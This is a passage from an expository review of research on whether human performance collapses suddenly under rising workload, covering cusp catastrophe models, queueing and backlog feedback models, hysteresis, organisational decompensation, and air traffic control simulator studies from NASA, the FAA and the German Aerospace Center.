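Researchers could raise the demand in small steps, then line up the individual performance curves at each person's limit before averaging them. If people really do drop suddenly, the average curve would stay steep, and the curves before alignment would show how widely the limits differed. This would take many more trials per person, and practice and tiredness would change the limit during the session.

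### Fitting a cusp to the scores

Guastello and his colleagues test for sudden change differently. They measure performance at two points and check whether a cusp model fits the scores better than a straight-line one. In their cusp model, load can make the performance of rigid people jump between two levels, while that of flexible people changes smoothly. The researchers must therefore measure both load and rigidity, using anxiety, for example, as a measure of rigidity.

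In *Cusp Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue*, Guastello, Boeh and colleagues (2012) tested students with a children's card game. The students first played alone for 50 minutes, matching riddles to 60 face-up picture cards. In a later session, 98 of them played an opponent with the cards face down. Some had a time limit, and some could win extra course credit. The cusp model used anxiety as the measure of rigidity and the extra credit as the load. It accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in how much students' scores changed between sessions, compared with 5 per cent for a straight-line model.

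The comparison is unfair because the cusp model includes each student's first score and the straight-line model of change leaves it out. The change is the second score minus the first, so the first score helps to predict the change even when the scores don't follow a cusp. If the two scores are unrelated and equally spread out, the first accounts for half the variation in the change.

In the card game, the first score did not significantly predict the second, so the two were probably close to unrelated. The comparison is inexact because the cusp model uses the first score in a more complicated form, but much of its 53 per cent could still come from this arithmetic. Guastello and colleagues fitted another straight-line model that included the first score, and it accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in the final score. The cusp model's 53 per cent refers to variation in the change between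 scores, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Two decades earlier, Alexander, Herbert and colleagues (1992) had criticized this kind of regression on change scores, which Guastello had proposed in the 1980s. In *An Examination of Least-Squares Regression Modeling of Catastrophe Theory*, they tested the method on computer-generated data sets, some from a true catastrophe model and some from a straight line, and found that it could not adequately tell them apart.

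We can also learn little about overload from the game. Extra credit gives people a reason to try harder, but it doesn't add cards or shorten the time for each one. Nobody raised its demands step by step to the point where players failed. In the fatigue part of the study, scores rose more than fourfold between the first ten minutes and the last, because students were learning the cards. The straight-line model of the final score also beat the cusp model in three of the five fatigue analyses.

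Guastello and colleagues later summarised five experiments, in which cusp models accounted for an average of 46 per cent of the variation in performance change, compared with 29 per cent for the best straight-line models. The experiments used different measures of rigidity or flexibility, including anxiety, frustration, conscientiousness, work ethic and whether people could choose the order of their tasks. Anxiety worked as a measure in the card game but not in an earlier memory experiment. Rigidity may well depend on the task, as Guastello and colleagues believe, but if researchers try enough measures, some will fit by chance.

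A study of teams avoided the problem with change scores in one of its main analyses by fitting the cusp to the distribution of scores within a session. In *Cusp Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue in Teams*, Guastello, Correro and Marra (2019) had 360 students play a board game in 44 groups, with each group acting as an emergency team defending a town against one or two monsters. The cusp model accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in the number of monsters killed, compared with 30 per cent for the straight-line model. The straight-line model accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in the points the team scored, and the cusp model for none.

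Teams seemed to jump between two levels of performance when measured by monsters killed, but not when measured by points, which rose in smaller steps. If overload caused such a jump, both measures should show some trace of it. The number of monsters killed could take only a few values, from 0 to 3 or 0 to 6 in a session, so those scores were bound to form clusters.

### Better evidence for a jump

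A better fit than a straight line is only weak evidence for a cusp, because many smooth curves would also fit better, including an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat, then very steep, then flat again. *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R*, by Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers, describes software that can compare the cusp with this kind of curve as well as with a straight line. It also recommends checking for direct signs of a cusp, such as sudden jumps and scores that cluster around two levels with few in between.

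Another sign is hysteresis, in which performance recovers only at a lower load than the one at which it failed. Researchers would test for this by raising the load until performance dropped, then slowly reducing it until performance recovered. According to the Santa Fe Institute's textbook chapter *Transitions in complex systems*, this takes precise experimental control. Random variation makes both the failure and the recovery happen early, which narrows the gap between the two loads or removes it. Human performance varies a good deal from minute to minute, so failing to find hysteresis would not prove it was absent.

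Szalma and Teo could not look for hysteresis, because the demand stayed constant within each condition. The security camera experiment came closer, since the pace increased for some students and decreased for others. In *Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload*, Guastello, Malon and colleagues report less fatigue among those who started fast, and suggest that training at varied speeds could protect against it. But this compares different people after different sequences of speeds, so it doesn't show that anyone failed at one load and recovered at another.

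Newer work has not settled whether performance falls suddenly. Doohan and colleagues' heat experiment did not increase the task's demands. A 2026 paper, *Conceptual qualitative system dynamics model for simulation of perceived workload*, simulates an imaginary industrial worker over a working day. Acute stress appears whenever the worker's accumulated attention passes a set threshold, and performance peaks before lunch and declines afterwards, even though the load stays the same. The modellers chose the threshold, so the simulation can't show whether real people have one.

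## Why would someone who is coping suddenly stop coping?

If a controller copes with 90 aircraft an hour but fails at 91, something must have magnified the effect of one extra aircraft. There are four possible explanations, ordered roughly from mild to severe. Tasks can form a queue, and waiting times grow very fast once the controller has almost no time to spare. Late work can create more work. A controller who has fallen behind may be unable to catch up. Finally, the colleagues who usually help can run out of capacity themselves. A queue clears when traffic eases, but a controller whose colleagues are also overloaded has nobody to turn to. Researchers have measured how heavy load affects people afterwards, but most of the other evidence comes from mathematical models and case studies.

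### Tasks waiting in line

Suppose tasks reach a controller at random, at an average rate of λ a minute, and the controller handles them one at a time in order of arrival. Each task takes *s* minutes on average, but some take much longer than others. Task times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the time already spent on a task doesn't help predict how much remains. Utilisation is λ*s*, the share of each minute that tasks take up.

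Let *T* be the average time between a task's arrival and its completion, and *L* the average number of unfinished tasks. A new task finds *L* others ahead of it on average. Each of them still needs *s* minutes, and then the new task needs *s* minutes of its own:

*T* = *s* + *Ls*

A general rule called Little's law links the two unknowns. If two tasks arrive every minute and each stays for three minutes, there must be six unfinished tasks on average, so *L* = λ*T*. Putting this into the first equation gives *T* = *s* + λ*sT*, and therefore:

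*T* = *s* / (1 − λ*s*)

The bottom of the fraction is the controller's share of free time. If the time per task stays the same, halving the free time doubles the delay.

The next table uses invented figures for illustration. The controller shortens each task as the tasks become more frequent, but can't safely go below 12 seconds.

| Tasks per minute | Seconds per task | Utilisation | Average time to completion | Average number unfinished |
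|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 60 seconds | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 67% | 60 seconds | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 75% | 60 seconds | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 80% | 60 seconds | 4 |
| 4.5 | 12 | 90% | 120 seconds | 9 |
| 4.75 | 12 | 95% | 240 seconds | 19 |
| 5 | 12 | 100% | Unbounded | Unbounded |

As taskload rises from 1 to 4 tasks a minute, the delay stays the same. It has doubled by 4.5 tasks a minute and doubled again by 4.75. At 5 a minute, the line of waiting tasks has no stable length and tends to keep growing.

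The delay for pilots would not change until the rate passed 4 tasks a minute. Time per task would be a much more useful measure, since it would already have fallen from 30 seconds to 12, but an observer would also have to know that 12 seconds was the controller's minimum. A controller who could safely get down to 10 seconds would keep the delay at 60 seconds up to 5 tasks a minute, but at 4 a minute both controllers would have the same delay and time per task.

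These figures are long-run averages, and a traffic peak may end before the queue gets that long. If tasks arrive at 5.5 a minute for ten minutes and the controller finishes about 5 a minute, roughly five tasks are left over, or one minute's work. When the rate drops back to 4 a minute, the backlog clears in about five minutes. So a queue's curve can look very steep on a graph even though the failure develops slowly enough for people to notice.

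Real controllers take tasks in order of urgency rather than arrival. They turn two converging aircraft before they consider a request for a short cut, so urgent tasks may hardly wait even when the average delay is four minutes. They also drop tasks. If one task in five is an optional request, refusing all such requests cuts the load from 5 tasks a minute to 4. And they batch tasks, for instance by giving a whole stream of arrivals the same speed. Each of these habits either lets controllers take on more load before delays rise steeply or shifts the delay onto less important work.

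The delays also depend on the assumption that tasks arrive at random times. If tasks came at perfectly even intervals and each took exactly 12 seconds, none would wait until the rate passed 5 a minute, and the curve would bend even more sharply. The formula is therefore a poor way to estimate a particular controller's limit. But it does show that performance can hold steady as load rises and then fall steeply without any change in the controller at the limit, such as panic or exhaustion. Sperandio saw controllers switch to less demanding methods as traffic grew, but the delays in the table come only from the model.

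### Late work that makes more work

In the queue above, every task comes from outside, but a controller who falls behind also creates new ones. A pilot who gets no answer calls again. Two aircraft that needed a slight turn five minutes ago now need a sharp one, which may put a third aircraft in their way. The controller also has to correct any hurried instruction that a pilot misunderstands.

Even a few repeated tasks matter when a controller has almost no spare time. Suppose 4 new tasks arrive each minute, each takes 12 seconds, and one attempt in ten fails and must be repeated. The controller then faces 4.4 tasks a minute, and the average time to complete each attempt, including waiting, rises from 60 to 108 seconds. If one attempt in five fails, the controller faces 5 tasks a minute, which fill the whole minute, and the line grows without limit. Longer delays probably also cause a larger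 share of attempts to fail, which lengthens the delays further.

Rudolph and Repenning (2002) built a mathematical model of this kind of loop in *Disaster Dynamics*. They started from organisation theorist Karl Weick's account of the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, in which many small disruptions accumulated for an airline crew, and added findings from other disasters and from research on stress. The model represents load as interruptions, which are unexpected outside events that stop people from finishing what they are doing. It includes only interruptions that people already know how to handle, and measures each by the number of mental steps needed to handle it. A routine new aircraft might require a few steps from an experienced controller, and one with serious mechanical trouble many more.

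The model treats unfinished interruptions like water in a bath, with one flow in and one flow out:

- Change in backlog per minute = arrival rate − resolution rate
- Desired resolution rate = backlog / desired resolution time
- Stress = desired resolution rate / normal resolution rate
- Resolution rate = normal resolution rate × *f*(stress)

Rudolph and Repenning set the normal rate at 10 interruptions a minute and the desired time at one minute, so a backlog of 20 gives a stress of 2. An interruption that someone handles wrongly stays in the backlog. The function *f* is an inverted U. At first, a larger backlog makes people work faster, which brings the backlog back down. Beyond the peak, a larger backlog slows them because they have to keep track of more unfinished work and find it harder to decide what to do first.

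Invented figures make the consequence easier to see. Suppose 8 tasks arrive every minute:

| Unfinished tasks | Tasks finished per minute | Change in backlog per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | +2 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −2 |
| 15 | 9 | −1 |
| 20 | 8 | 0 |
| 25 | 6 | +2 |

The backlog can hold steady at two levels, 5 and 20, but only the lower one is stable. If a burst of calls pushes the backlog from 5 to 19, the controller works it back down to 5. If the burst pushes it to 21, the controller finishes slightly fewer than 8 tasks a minute, so the backlog grows and the pace drops further, even if traffic has returned to normal. Rudolph and Repenning call the upper level a tipping point.

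They tested their model with short bursts. When they doubled the arrival rate for one minute, the simulated organisation worked faster for a while and recovered. When they raised it by 120 per cent for one minute, the resolution rate climbed briefly, then fell below the normal arrival rate at about minute seven, and the backlog rose sharply. In further runs, a tiny difference in the size of the burst could determine whether the organisation recovered or collapsed.

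Heavier steady traffic leaves less room for bursts. In the table, raising arrivals from 8 to 9 a minute would move the two steady levels to about 7.5 and 15. The controller could then absorb a burst of about 7 tasks, compared with 15 before. At 10 a minute the two levels meet, and the controller can't absorb any burst. A controller may therefore seem to have a comfortable margin for steady traffic but already have little room for a sudden cluster of calls.

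Chance also plays a large part. Rudolph and Repenning ran two simulations with the same average arrival rate but twice as much variation in the second. The simulated system coped throughout the first. In the second, it coped for more than fifty minutes, then passed the tipping point and collapsed within a few minutes. They then ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation. At the lowest level, survival times ranged from 78 minutes to 15,000 minutes (more than ten days), and the runs differed only by chance. If controllers worked like this, a long run of good shifts would be weak evidence of a safe margin.

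In this model, adapting to load moves the tipping point further away but can't remove it. The tipping point exists whenever unfinished work accumulates and a large enough backlog slows people down. Reducing the incoming work is more effective, and controllers do this when they hold aircraft outside the sector. Stopping to rethink can make things worse because the backlog grows in the meantime. Briefing a helper also takes time, so the same help could rescue a controller with a backlog of 15 but push one with a backlog of 19 past the tipping point.

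This explanation depends on the downward half of the hump, where a growing backlog slows people down. If a large backlog only stopped them from speeding up, there would be no tipping point, just an ordinary queue. Rudolph and Repenning took the hump from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which they acknowledged is controversial but argued holds when people must act within minutes. They also cited experiments in which people gave more correct answers as information arrived faster, up to a point, and then fewer. Szalma and Teo's students showed a similar peak at about 16 numbers a minute.

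However, such experiments vary how fast new items arrive, while the model depends on the effect of a backlog. When Szalma and Teo's students missed a number, it disappeared from the screen, but a pilot who gets no answer still needs one. Rudolph and Repenning made the same complaint about laboratory studies of stress, in which the experimenter sets the stress level and poor performance doesn't raise it. A person's performance could decline gradually in such an experiment but collapse in a job where missed work still has to be done.

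The model probably exaggerates in the other direction by letting nothing expire. When an aircraft leaves the sector, its request for a short cut leaves with it, which takes some pressure off the controller. (A conflict between two aircraft also expires, but possibly in a collision.)

Not every model of this type collapses suddenly. *Human-based dynamics of mental workload in complicated systems* (Jafari, Zaeri and colleagues, 2019) represents mental resources as a stock that people use up and restore. In its simulation, the stock fell gradually to half its starting level. The simulated workload resembled the ratings of 12 Tehran metro drivers in a train simulator, though the drivers were doing their normal job and were not pushed to failure. One model collapses and the other declines slowly because their builders assumed different relationships between load and performance. Neither group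 measured how a person's working speed changes as unfinished tasks pile up.

### Two stable states

The catastrophe cusps that Hancock and Warm suggested have a short equation. Let *y* be performance, on a scale where zero lies midway between good and bad. In the cusp model, performance settles where:

*y*³ − *by* − *a* = 0

The first control variable, *a*, raises or lowers performance. For a controller, it could be capacity relative to taskload, so more traffic would lower *a*. The second, *b*, determines whether performance changes gradually or jumps. It could stand for rigidity (how few other ways of working the controller has left) or for how strongly late work creates more work. When *b* is zero or negative, each value of *a* gives one level of performance. When *b* is positive and 27*a*² is less than 4*b*³, each value of *a* gives three levels. The highest and lowest are stable, and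 the middle one is a tipping point between them.

A rigid controller might have *b* = 3, with *a* equal to 2 at 70 aircraft an hour, 0 at 80 and −2 at 90. As traffic grows from 70 to 90, performance slips from 2 to 1. Just past 90, the upper state disappears and performance drops to about −2. Removing a few aircraft doesn't undo this, because the lower state persists until traffic falls below 70, when performance climbs back. Because of this hysteresis, the same controller may be doing well or badly at 80 aircraft an hour, depending on what happened earlier. With *b* = −3, performance would move smoothly from 0.6 to −0.6 over the same range and return by the same path.

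In a simple queue, the backlog starts to shrink as soon as traffic drops below the limit. With hysteresis on this scale, a supervisor would have to remove more than 20 aircraft an hour before the backlog started to shrink. A supervisor who removed five and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that traffic wasn't the problem.

The equation describes a shape but not its cause, which could be Rudolph and Repenning's loop. In the table above, a controller with 5 unfinished tasks keeps up with 8 new ones a minute, but a controller with 25 finishes only 6 a minute, so arrivals would have to fall below 6 before the backlog shrank. The loop doesn't match the cusp exactly, because its backlog grows without end and a cusp needs a stable bad state. Something would have to stop the growth, such as aircraft leaving the sector or neighbouring sectors sending no more. Fits of the cusp to performance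 scores, mainly by Guastello and colleagues, are too weak to show that people have two stable states.

### Performance after a peak

Laboratory researchers have looked more directly at whether a period of heavy demand affects what people do next. They call any such effect hysteresis, a looser meaning than in the cusp model. A person who is slow for a minute after a peak in demand shows hysteresis in this sense, even if they then recover completely with no further cut in demand.

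Cumming and Croft came closest to the stricter test in 1973. They gave participants a shadowing task, which required repeating information as it arrived. The pace rose in steps and then fell in steps. Performance suffered as the pace fell, according to *Cognitive Workload and Workload Transitions Elicit Curvilinear Hemodynamics During Spatial Working Memory*. A cusp would produce this result, but so would tiredness, because the fall in pace always came second.

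The same paper concludes that changes in demand in either direction generally harm performance, and mentions evidence that a drop can do more harm than a rise. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of research with a flight-like multitasking test, describes an experiment in which people went from a hard version of the test to an easy one. They did worse on the easy part than they did in trials that were easy throughout.

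These after-effects don't always last. In a visual detection experiment by Matthews (1986), performance dipped when demand fell suddenly, then recovered after about a minute. Gluckman and colleagues (1993) found a dip in the first ten minutes after people went from two tasks to one, but none in the next ten. In two later experiments, the dip lasted until the end of the session, which was 9 minutes in one and 16 in the other, so it's unclear when it would have ended.

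Gluckman and colleagues offered two explanations. Heavy demand may use up mental resources that take time to recover. Or people may keep dividing their attention in the way that suited the harder job, and take a while to notice that it no longer fits. For example, a controller might still be refusing shortcuts and planning only three minutes ahead when there is time for more. Rest would help in the first case, and a reminder that the rush was over might be enough in the second.

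Other experiments found the opposite effect. Kim, House and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking*, had 20 people do four flight-like tasks at once through four minutes of low demand, four of high and four of low again. On one task, people reacted faster after the high-demand period, averaging 1.4 to 1.5 seconds compared with 1.7 to 1.85 before it. They also rated their workload lower, at 52 out of 100 compared with 57, and kept a cursor on target about as accurately as before.

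Practice could explain much of this. The participants were new to the test and trained for only about 15 minutes, they had always had more practice by the easy period after the peak than by the one before it, and nobody did only easy periods for comparison. But practice can't explain every result in this literature. *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload* (2020) compared changing demand with constant demand and found that people were faster and more accurate when demand changed, perhaps because the changes helped them manage their effort.

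Strain may continue after a peak in load, even when the work gets easier. In *The Effect Of Prior Task Loading On Mental Workload*, 32 people drove in a simulator with a navigation system that failed during the drive. Their workload rose when the system failed and stayed elevated until the end of the drive. A supervisor who relied on ratings after a peak might therefore think a controller was still close to the limit when the controller had already regained spare capacity.

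The evidence as a whole supports short after-effects, but their direction is uncertain. It doesn't establish two stable states, because researchers generally switched people between demanding and easy conditions they could manage, rather than pushing them into breakdown and then slowly reducing demand. If performance recovers by itself while demand stays the same, the person was only slow to adjust. A second stable state would last as long as demand stayed between the two thresholds.

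### When the help runs out too

Much of a controller's capacity to handle extra load comes from neighbouring sectors and spare colleagues. *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by David Woods and Matthieu Branlat, describes how such support fails. In one pattern, called decompensation, a system uses up its capacity to adapt while the problems keep spreading. For a time its responses hide the growing disturbance, and the results look normal. When it has no responses left, the whole accumulated disturbance shows at once.

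Suppose three adjacent sectors each have room for 15 more aircraft an hour and share one spare controller. Each sector's controller can truthfully say that help is available. Then a thunderstorm closes part of the first sector, and its controller asks the second to hold traffic. The second sector fills up, and its controller calls in the spare. When the third sector gets busy ten minutes later, its controller has no neighbour with room and no one to call. Traffic in the third sector may be well below the level that was manageable there the day before.

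Sectors can also make things worse for one another. Refusing aircraft is a sensible way for a controller to protect a sector, but if every sector does it, the traffic has nowhere to go. Woods and Branlat call this working at cross-purposes. It resembles Rudolph and Repenning's loop on a larger scale, since one sector's way of reducing its load adds to the next sector's taskload.

Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses "brittleness" to mean a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its limits. Its opposite is graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch beyond its normal range by bringing in new people, methods and priorities. His example is a hospital emergency department that reorganises itself after a disaster with many casualties. Similarly, a control centre supervisor who sees a storm coming might call in staff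 early and agree with neighbouring centres which flights to delay.

Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation by comparing a system's remaining capacity with what current and approaching demands will require. Unlike margin, this measure accounts for demand that has yet to arrive. For example, room for 15 more aircraft an hour is enough if 5 more are coming, but not if 20 are.

He also gives a reason why organisations may let this happen without noticing. Skilled staff see bottlenecks coming and quietly work around them, so managers see good results and think the system has more spare capacity than it does. Under pressure to produce more, they may then cut the resources that made those results possible. For example, cutting a controller who is idle in quiet periods may seem to save money, but three sectors may later need that person at once.

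The support for these ideas comes mainly from case studies, including hospitals, military history and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. These cases show that organisations do run out of responses, but not how often that leads to a sudden collapse, because people tend to study the dramatic failures. Woods's definition doesn't help to predict a collapse either, because a system counts as brittle if it collapses quickly, and he allows that the boundary of its normal range may be crisp or blurred. To test the idea, someone would have to estimate the remaining capacity of many control centres beforehand, including those where nothing went wrong.

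### Observations that would tell them apart

Researchers could separate the four explanations using a simulator that recorded when each task arose, when the controller started and finished it, and whether it came back. They would raise traffic past the controller's limit for a few minutes, then return it to a level the controller had handled before.

| Explanation | During the overload | After traffic returns to the earlier level |
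|---|---|---|
| Queue | The controller keeps finishing tasks at top speed while the line grows | The backlog starts to shrink at once |
| Late work makes more work | Repeated calls and corrections per aircraft increase, and the controller finishes fewer tasks a minute | The backlog shrinks after one burst but keeps growing after a slightly larger one |
| Two stable states | Performance jumps, with few scores in between | Performance settles at a low level and recovers only when traffic falls much further |
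| Exhausted help | Colleagues and neighbours answer requests late or refuse them | Recovery depends on when the others are free again |

Several of these explanations could be true together. A loop in which late work creates more work may produce the two states, so finding hysteresis wouldn't rule the loop out. Counting repeated calls and corrections would show whether the loop was operating. To test whether controllers stop coping when no one is free to help, researchers could give the same controller the same traffic twice, once with a colleague available and once with that colleague busy.

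Tiredness, or losing the picture of where the aircraft are going, could be mistaken for any of the first three causes. A researcher could check for them by pausing the simulation after a breakdown, removing the backlog and restarting with the usual traffic. A controller who had only been overwhelmed by unfinished tasks should perform normally within moments. One who was exhausted or had lost the picture would still struggle without the backlog.

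## What happens when simulated traffic is raised until controllers cannot cope?

Researchers have mostly used air traffic simulators to find out how many aircraft one controller can handle. They usually asked controllers how loaded they felt, and got conflicting results on whether the feeling of load rises suddenly or steadily. Fewer researchers counted what went wrong. In one study where they did, participants resolved nearly all conflicts at twice the normal traffic but little more than half at three times, and the researchers did not test the levels in between.

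### Finding the limit by steps

*A Non-Linear Relationship Between Controller Workload, Task Load, and Traffic Density* (Lee, Mercer and colleagues, 2005) describes informal tests at NASA's Ames Research Center to find the most traffic a controller could manage. Two certified controllers each worked a copy of the same sector, while two retired controllers acted as their supervisors and handled the surrounding traffic. The equipment was advanced for its time and let a controller plan a new route on the screen and send it straight to the aircraft's navigation computer, with little talking on the radio.

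Each run lasted 30 to 40 minutes, with traffic building up for the first 15 minutes and then staying level. The first run used an amount of traffic that the controllers had handled well in training. Afterwards, the group discussed whether they could have taken more. The next run had four more aircraft if they thought so, or two fewer if they judged the traffic unmanageable. This continued until they agreed on a maximum for the sector. Psychologists call this a staircase procedure and use it to find thresholds such as the faintest sound a person can hear.

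Before the test, the researchers asked the participants what "unmanageable" meant, and were surprised by how closely the answers agreed. The participants said traffic becomes unmanageable when the controller loses the mental picture of it, which they called the "flick". A controller with the picture acts early and gives pilots good service, while one who has lost it can only react to conflicts. They thought safety was already compromised by then, even if no two aircraft had come too close. One recalled a training run in which he was startled to see an aircraft for the first time when it was already heading for another in the middle of his sector, though luckily at a different altitude.

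The table shows the average number of aircraft under control in the busiest ten minutes.

| Sector | Moderate workload | Maximum | Unmanageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardmore | 17.2 | 19.9 | 22.7 |
| Wichita Falls | 15.0 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| Amarillo | Training runs only | 21 | 23 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that moderate workload quickly became unmanageable with only a few more aircraft. Participants similarly said that a controller near the maximum may feel fine, but one more problem, even a simple request for a new altitude, can be too much.

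### How few is a few?

At Ardmore, the unmanageable level had 5.5 more aircraft than the moderate level, an increase of 32 per cent. The work grew by more than that. The number of pairs of aircraft that might conflict rises from 136 with 17 aircraft to 253 with 23, and handoffs to and from other sectors rose from 58 to 80. Even if workload rose only in proportion to the work, a controller would notice an increase of this size.

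The last step, from maximum to unmanageable traffic, is better evidence for a narrow limit. It took 14 per cent more aircraft at Ardmore and about 10 per cent more at Amarillo, though 27 per cent more at Wichita Falls. But the researchers changed the traffic by two or four aircraft at a time, so they could not tell whether controllers lost control gradually as several aircraft were added or all at once.

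Wichita Falls is also odd because the controllers had slightly fewer aircraft at maximum workload than at moderate workload. Lee and colleagues couldn't explain this. Because of a fault, the system logged the count there only every five minutes. The controllers did accept four more handoffs and issue 3 to 11 more instructions in the busier run, so the number of aircraft was evidently a poor measure of taskload in that sector.

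The number of instructions is a less clear guide in other sectors. At Ardmore, one controller gave 22 instructions at moderate workload and 32 at the maximum, and the other gave 32 and 40. Neither total changed much when the traffic became unmanageable. Both controllers may already have been working as fast as they could, like an overloaded server in a simple queue, or the extra aircraft may have needed few instructions. In all three sectors, one of the controllers also used the screen's memory aids and route displays less in the unmanageable runs than in the maximum ones. This controller seems to have adapted to the load by dropping some checks to save time.

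The test's main weakness is that it measured the opinion of four people who knew its purpose. They sorted the runs into three categories by discussion, and Lee and colleagues do not report how many errors the controllers made in each. The results show that the group's opinion changed over a fairly small range of traffic, but they can't show that the controllers' performance did.

A later NASA study of the Amarillo sector provides better evidence about the feeling of overload. Controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes, and Lee and colleagues compared the ratings with the peak number of aircraft in each interval. Ratings stayed low up to 16 aircraft, then climbed quickly between 16 and 22. An S-shaped curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line or an exponential curve, as Hancock and Warm's model predicts for the edge of the comfort zone.

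If workload does jump like this, the ratings give only a late warning. The earlier test put Amarillo's maximum at 21 aircraft, so the ratings would start to climb only about five aircraft before it. If one more aircraft entered than left each minute, the sector would reach its maximum about five minutes later, which leaves time for one or two ratings. Lee and colleagues point out that a planner who measured workload in light traffic and extended the trend in a straight line to heavier traffic would badly underestimate the load at 22 aircraft.

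### A straight line instead

A year later, Hah, Willems and Phillips at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not find the S-curve. For *The Effect of Air Traffic Increase on Controller Workload*, they had pairs of controllers work a fictional sector in three runs, with 21, 27 or 35 aircraft, though the actual number varied from 14 to 38. One controller in each pair ran the radar position and the other assisted. Computer problems spoiled the data from two of the eight pairs.

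The radar controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10, where 9 or 10 meant that they would probably have to leave some tasks unfinished. The ratings rose in a straight line:

Rating = 0.306 × number of aircraft − 3.373

A straight line fitted to the ratings gives about 3 at 20 aircraft and 7 at 35, and accounted for 52 per cent of their variation. A curve accounted for 53 per cent, which was not a significant improvement, and an S-curve fitted worse than the line. Hah and colleagues add that Lee's full analysis used only three controllers and did not test whether the S-curve's better fit could be due to chance.

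The two results may be less opposed than they look. If each controller's workload jumps at a different number of aircraft, combined ratings from several controllers can form a straight line, just as averages can hide individual collapses in performance. The line also fitted badly in lighter traffic, accounting for only 3 per cent of the variation up to 26 aircraft, the top of Lee's range. A narrower range weakens any correlation, but the fit would also be poor if ratings hardly responded to traffic at first and then began to climb. The FAA's controllers also worked in pairs and had to keep aircraft only 3 miles apart instead of 5, so 26 aircraft may have been a lighter load for them than for a controller working alone.

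Supervisors would have had difficulty judging a controller's remaining margin from workload ratings, because the same number meant different things for different people. In three of the six teams, the radar controllers didn't rate their workload high even with more than 30 aircraft, although Hah and colleagues saw them having difficulty with the traffic. A supervisor who relied on a high rating as the warning sign would have acted too late for those controllers.

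### Radio calls and a sick passenger

The German Aerospace Center tested a larger group on the approach to a medium-sized German airport. Fürstenau and Radüntz (2021), in *Power law model for subjective mental workload*, analysed the results from 16 controllers and five centre employees who knew the job well enough. Traffic arrived at 25, 35, 45 or 55 aircraft an hour, with the highest rate deliberately set above the sector's capacity of 45. In half the runs, a pilot reported a sick passenger ten minutes into the run and needed priority.

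Participants rated their workload from 1 to 5 every five minutes. A 5 meant that they were behind on the task and losing track of the full picture, much like "unmanageable" in the NASA test. The researchers also counted the controllers' radio calls. They fitted a curve to each measure, where *n* is the number of aircraft an hour, *I* the workload rating and *R* the number of calls an hour:

*I* = 5 / (1 + 4*e*^(−*n*/26.3))

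*R* = 400 × (2 / (1 + *e*^(−*n*/20.9)) − 1)

Both curves level off at a limit. For the ratings, it is the top of the scale. For the calls, it is the time available: a call of 4 seconds, a reply of the same length and a pause of 1 second take 9 seconds, and an hour has room for 400 of those. Combining the two equations removes the traffic and links workload directly to radio calls:

*I* / (5 − *I*) = ¼ × ((400 + *R*) / (400 − *R*))^0.79

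This is a power law, the kind of equation psychologists use to relate the physical strength of a light or sound to how strong it seems. A higher exponent means that felt workload increases more for a given increase in radio calls. In runs with the sick passenger, the exponent was between 1.03 and 1.06.

The next table gives values calculated from the fitted curves.

| Aircraft per hour | Calls per hour, ordinary runs | Workload, ordinary runs | Workload with a sick passenger |
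|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 214 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 35 | 274 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 317 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 55 | 346 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Ratings rise steadily, by slightly less than half a point for each extra 10 aircraft an hour, even beyond the sector's capacity. The model's S-shape is not evidence of a threshold, because Fürstenau and Radüntz assumed that shape in advance and any rating has to level off at 5. At 55 aircraft an hour, the average participant was still well short of losing the picture, though the radio was in use most of the time and controllers had shortened their calls from 4 seconds to 3.6.

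The sick passenger made a difference only above about 31 aircraft an hour. Fürstenau and Radüntz had predicted this, because a direct route for one aircraft is easy to find until others are in the way. Controllers also made slightly fewer calls in these runs, perhaps because they put the other aircraft on standard procedures, as Sperandio's controllers did in heavy traffic.

Still, the effect was only about a quarter of a point at the heaviest traffic, much smaller than would be expected if a single request could overwhelm a controller, as the NASA participants thought. The averages probably understate the effect because they cover 21 people, some of whom may have struggled much more than others, and include the ten minutes before the emergency.

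### Demand that rises and falls

These studies compared whole runs or moments at different traffic levels. NASA researchers also studied what happens when demand changes within a run, and whether performance changes at the same time as workload. In *Task Demand Variation in Air Traffic Control*, Edwards, Gabets and colleagues tested eight retired controllers in 90-minute simulations. Traffic stayed at one level for 20 minutes, then took 10 minutes to change to the next, so each run went high-low-high or low-high-low. The controllers had to keep aircraft apart and get those bound for Phoenix to a point on their route on schedule.

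The controllers rated their workload every three minutes on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers measured performance by how late the aircraft were, because controllers tend to protect safety and let efficiency fall first.

| Type of run | Measure | First period | Middle period | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-low-high | Workload | 3.67 | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| High-low-high | Average delay | 13.9 seconds | 7.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds early |
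| Low-high-low | Workload | 2.78 | 4.06 | 3.33 |
| Low-high-low | Average delay | 10.5 seconds | 9.9 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Edwards, Martin and colleagues (2017) found, in *The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control*, that workload rose and fell with traffic, while the average delay shrank throughout. The average can hide inconsistent timing, because an aircraft that is 20 seconds early cancels out one that is 20 seconds late. The controllers' timing had become less consistent by the last busy period of the high-low-high runs, when delays had a standard deviation of 21 seconds, compared with 13 to 14 in the other busy periods.

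The 2017 paper also compared this manual work with runs in which software found and resolved the conflicts, leaving the controllers mainly to keep arrivals on schedule. In the high-low-high runs, delay correlated moderately with workload (0.39 for manual work and 0.58 with the software). In the low-high-low runs, there was almost no correlation (−0.09 and −0.10).

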